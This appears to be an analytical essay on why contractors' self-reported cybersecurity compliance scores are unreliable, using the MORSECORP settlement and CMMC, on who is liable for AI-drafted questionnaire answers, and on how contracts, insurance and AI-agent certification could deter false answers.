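MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company, had contracts with the US Army and Air Force that required it to follow NIST SP 800-171, a government standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information. The standard has 110 requirements. A contractor's score starts at 110 and falls by one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, to a minimum of −203.

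The lawsuit date below comes from Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*, and the other dates come from the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | MORSECORP reports a score of 104 |
| July 2022 | A consultant tells the company that its score is actually −142 |
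| January 2023 | The company's head of security files a whistleblower lawsuit |
| March 2023 | The government serves a subpoena |
| June 2023 | MORSECORP updates its score |
| March 2025 | The Department of Justice announces a $4.6 million settlement |

The lawsuit relied on the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment to the government. MORSECORP admitted the scores and dates, and that the lack of some controls could have led to significant exploitation of its network. The settlement resolved the fraud allegations without a trial. According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ's Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*, the complaint alleged that senior executives knew of a "chronic failure" to comply and that false statements had helped the company win contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

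The score was wrong by 246 points, but the case began with an employee rather than a Pentagon check. A whistleblower can receive 15–30% of what the government recovers, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, the law firm that represented the head of security. The whistleblower in this case received $851,000, or 18.5%.

Automation could make whistleblowers less likely to expose false answers. If one analyst and an answering tool handle every questionnaire, few employees will know that an answer is false. But a tool that logs each draft, source and edit would give a whistleblower better evidence.

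The settlement may also have been small compared with the profit from a false score. Suppose a vendor uses false answers to win $20 million of contracts with a 10% profit margin. The gain is $2 million, so a penalty of $4.6 million deters lying only if the chance of detection exceeds 43%. Legal fees and lost future contracts would lower that threshold.

Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the case as the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outsider gave it a lower one. The settlement gives companies a reason to correct their scores quickly, but some may avoid outside assessments because a bad result would prove they knew their own score was too high.

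### What contractors did when they expected a check

The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) assigns "Low" confidence to any score a contractor gives itself. For a more reliable score, government staff read the contractor's security plan, which should explain how the contractor meets each requirement.

In March 2022, the Pentagon's contract management agency announced that it would begin surveying these plans. Its staff would not verify that contractors had put the plans into practice (Friedman, 2022, *Pentagon agency to conduct contractor compliance survey based on NIST standard*). Even so, 156 contractors cut their own scores by more than 100 points over the next four months, including one that went from a perfect 110 to −203 (Snodgrass, 2022, *CMMC Update*, citing an agency presentation).

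The announcement made a review more likely without increasing the penalty for a false score, so the corrections are good evidence that the chance of being caught affects what companies report. Publicity about the reviews may also have taught some contractors how to calculate the score. Etactics' *Cyber AB September Town Hall* (2022) reports that the agency noticed some large increases too.

The same presentation compared 16 contractors' own scores, which averaged 56, with the agency's, which averaged −58. The agency had planned to choose contractors with a range of scores, so the 16 may not be typical. Snodgrass attributes the gap to contractors' poor understanding of the standard, which the agency also considered a possible explanation.

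Some of the 114-point gap probably reflects poor writing rather than poor security, because a plan that only restated a requirement didn't earn credit. One assessor told contractors not to bring her a 20-page plan, since her own five-person company's plan had more than 100 pages. A language model can now write a plan that long in minutes, so the same review would be easier to pass today, even for a contractor that hadn't added any security controls.

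Formal enforcement was much rarer than these corrections. MORSECORP's was the ninth settlement under the Justice Department's 2021 cyber-fraud initiative, and the third to focus on these controls, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). Three cases would be about 2% of the 156 contractors that made large corrections. This isn't a true detection rate, because many of those contractors may have made honest mistakes and some lawsuits may still have been secret. Still, it suggests a contractor in 2022 had little reason to expect a penalty.

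### Why the Pentagon paused outside assessments

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check contractors' claims more thoroughly. The first phase, which began in November 2025, requires self-assessments. The second phase would have required many contractors to hire an authorised outside assessor from November 10, 2026. The Pentagon expected about 35% of contractors to need one, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025).

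On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase. The Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) cites the cost to small businesses and a shortage of assessors. Crowell & Moring's *Department of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) explains that contracting officers must also remove requirements for outside assessments from existing contracts.

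Contractors that handle sensitive information still have to meet the 110 requirements. They assess themselves every three years and affirm their compliance every year, according to the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer. Government staff assess selected contractors.

By September, the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses to a request for comments, and over half supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). Many came from contractors that would have had to pay for assessments, so this support is not evidence that self-reported scores are accurate. By late October, a task force had outlined several short- and medium-term reforms (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

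The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits CMMC assessors, argues that self-assessment has already failed, despite the threat of the False Claims Act. It obviously stands to gain from outside assessment, but it also admits that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and government assessment that followed. One reason it gives is that security staff who report a gap may seem to be admitting poor performance.

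About 2,000 contractors had obtained a certificate from an outside assessor by August 2026, according to the Cyber AB. The reliability of those certificates depends partly on how well the Department of Defense vets the assessors. Its inspector general's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* found that the department had not implemented the authorisation process effectively.

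Contractors' own scores have risen sharply, according to an annual survey by the compliance company CyberSheath, which MeriTalk and Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) report.

| Survey year | Average self-reported score | Extremely or very confident that their score is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
| 2025 | +33 | 89% |
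| 2026 | +51 | 65% |

The 2026 survey of 302 contractors took place in May, when they still expected outside assessments to begin in November. They may have become less confident because they were examining their controls more carefully, which could have made their scores more accurate. They may also have been inflating their scores. The survey data cannot be used to distinguish these explanations because nobody reassessed the contractors.

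### Who is responsible for an answer that AI drafted

After July 2022, MORSECORP could not plausibly claim to be unaware of the lower score, because its consultant had reported it. When AI drafts an answer, there may be no point at which anyone learns it is false. Suppose a tool drafts a yes from an outdated policy, an analyst approves 320 answers in an afternoon, and an executive signs the form. Both the analyst and the executive could truthfully say they didn't know the answer was false.

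Under the False Claims Act, "knowingly" also covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government need not prove specific intent to defraud. A company that finds errors in its drafts and then sends hundreds more to the government unread could therefore be liable. A company that checks its drafts against records and misses one mistake would have a much better defence.

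In the simpler case of *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The ruling decided a small negligence claim and does not bind courts elsewhere, but a vendor that sends AI-drafted answers in its own name would probably also struggle to blame the tool.

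A vendor that carelessly gives a false answer, without knowing it is false, may have to compensate the customer but escape the heavier penalties for fraud. Automation could therefore reduce the penalty a vendor expects, without any change in the law.

CMMC addresses part of this problem by requiring a named person, the "affirming official", to vouch for the company's compliance (Federal Register, 2025). A bank could similarly ask a vendor to have a named executive confirm its answers every year and to keep a record of who approved each draft. The executive would then have a personal reason to ask how staff had checked the answers.

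The Cyber AB says an AI tool cannot be the sole authority that issues a CMMC certificate, because human assessors must remain responsible for the result.

### What a contract can add

A private buyer can write the vendor's answers into the contract as warranties, which are promises that the answers are true. A vendor usually breaches a warranty if the answer is false, even if it didn't know, so warranties are especially useful for AI-drafted answers. The buyer can also ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover specified losses, such as claims by the buyer's customers after a data breach.

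Contracts often cap what the vendor would have to pay, and a small vendor may not be able to pay even that much. The table shows how this affects the earlier example, in which a lie earns $200,000.

| Most the vendor would actually pay | Chance of detection needed to deter the lie |
|---|---|
| $2 million | 10% |
| $1 million | 20% |
| $300,000, if the contract caps liability at one year's fees | 67% |
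| $150,000, if this is all a start-up owns | No chance is high enough |

Some contracts remove the liability cap for fraud. That exception may not help the buyer if a tool drafted the false answer and nobody at the vendor knew it was false.

It can also be hard to show that a false answer caused harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a breach, a 30% chance that investigators trace it to the missing control and a 50% chance that the buyer then pursues a claim. The vendor would have to pay only 1.5% of the time, so even a $2 million penalty would cost it $30,000 on average.

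The buyer could instead reserve the right to inspect records, and to end the contract and recover some fees if an answer is false, even if no breach has occurred. A fixed payment for each false answer would also avoid having to trace harm, but courts in many countries refuse to enforce sums far out of proportion to the buyer's likely loss or legitimate interest.

Heavy penalties can drive away sound vendors too. If a sound vendor has a 2% chance of giving a false answer by mistake and owing $2 million for it, its expected penalty is $40,000. In the earlier market example, a sound vendor earned at most $30,000 per sale, so it would refuse this contract. A buyer can reduce the problem by letting vendors correct an answer without penalty before anyone challenges it, which gives a vendor that finds an error a reason to report it.

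### When an insurer cancels the policy

Insurers can seek rescission, which cancels a policy as if it had never existed. In *Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022), the insurer alleged that an electronics manufacturer had falsely said it used multi-factor login to protect its systems. After a ransomware attack, Travelers learned that the manufacturer used multi-factor login only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to rescind the policy, so the court never ruled on whether the manufacturer's statement justified rescission.

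An insurer may not need to prove that an answer was false to refuse a claim. The Canadian city of Hamilton said in 2025 that its insurer had refused a claim after a ransomware attack because the city had not fully introduced multi-factor login. The policy excluded losses caused by the lack of it.

These remedies work best when the applicant expects to make a claim, because the claim prompts the investigation. Suppose a vendor has a 10% chance of a $2 million incident, and the insurer would discover a false answer 80% of the time. Lying about a control would cost the vendor an average of $160,000 in lost cover, so it would be foolish to lie for a $20,000 discount on the premium.

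The bank benefits from this only indirectly, and rescission can hurt it. If the insurer rescinds a vendor's policy after a breach, the money that would have compensated the vendor's customers may be lost. A bank that relies on a vendor's insurance therefore also relies on the answers the vendor gave its insurer.

The bank could ask to see that application, though vendors may be reluctant to share it. If a vendor told its insurer that multi-factor login covers only some systems but told customers that it covers everything, the bank could investigate the contradiction.

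### Does an insurer that certifies AI pay for its mistakes?

If an insurer covers the AI systems it certifies, it loses money when it certifies a bad one. AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint certificate in October 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

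AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1, shows what such a review might involve. The accounting firm KPMG obtained the certificate for its aIQ Capture platform after more than 900 technical tests, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. The tests covered false statements by the AI, harmful content, high-risk subjects and prompt injection, in which an attacker uses hidden or hostile instructions to try to take control of an agent. KPMG said the tests revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities.

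The 900 tests covered several different risks, so they provide less evidence about each one than 900 tests of a single risk would. If 225 concerned prompt injection and the agent passed them all, a buyer could be 95% confident only that the agent's failure rate on similar, independent attacks was below about 1.3%.

Outside firms audit companies against AIUC-1. Schellman became the first authorised auditor in February (Schellman, 2026). Sensiba, another accounting firm, has provisional accreditation and must complete a witness audit, in which an accreditor observes its work, before full accreditation. This process lets AIUC check auditors before relying on them, but auditors will also need checks later, when they have paying clients to keep.

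According to KPMG's announcement, AIUC offers certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. A certificate alone includes no promise of compensation, so whether AIUC pays for a mistaken one depends on the insurance. Suppose a weak agent has a 20% chance of causing a $1 million insured loss. If AIUC charged $50,000 for certification and a $60,000 premium, and bore the loss itself, it would lose $90,000 on average by approving that agent. If it sold only the certificate, or another insurer bore the loss, it would keep its certification fee even when the agent failed.

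A bank should therefore ask whether the vendor has insured the certified agent, whether the policy covers harm to customers, and who would bear the losses. A policy sold by AIUC would not by itself make AICPA or the auditors bear them, although a bad certificate could damage their reputations or lead to lawsuits.

The bank could learn more from the premium than from the certificate. In the example, an insurer would need to charge at least $200,000 to cover the weak agent's expected losses, compared with $50,000 for a sound agent with a 5% chance of the same loss. But insurers have only a short record of claims involving AI agents, so for now their premiums are partly guesses.
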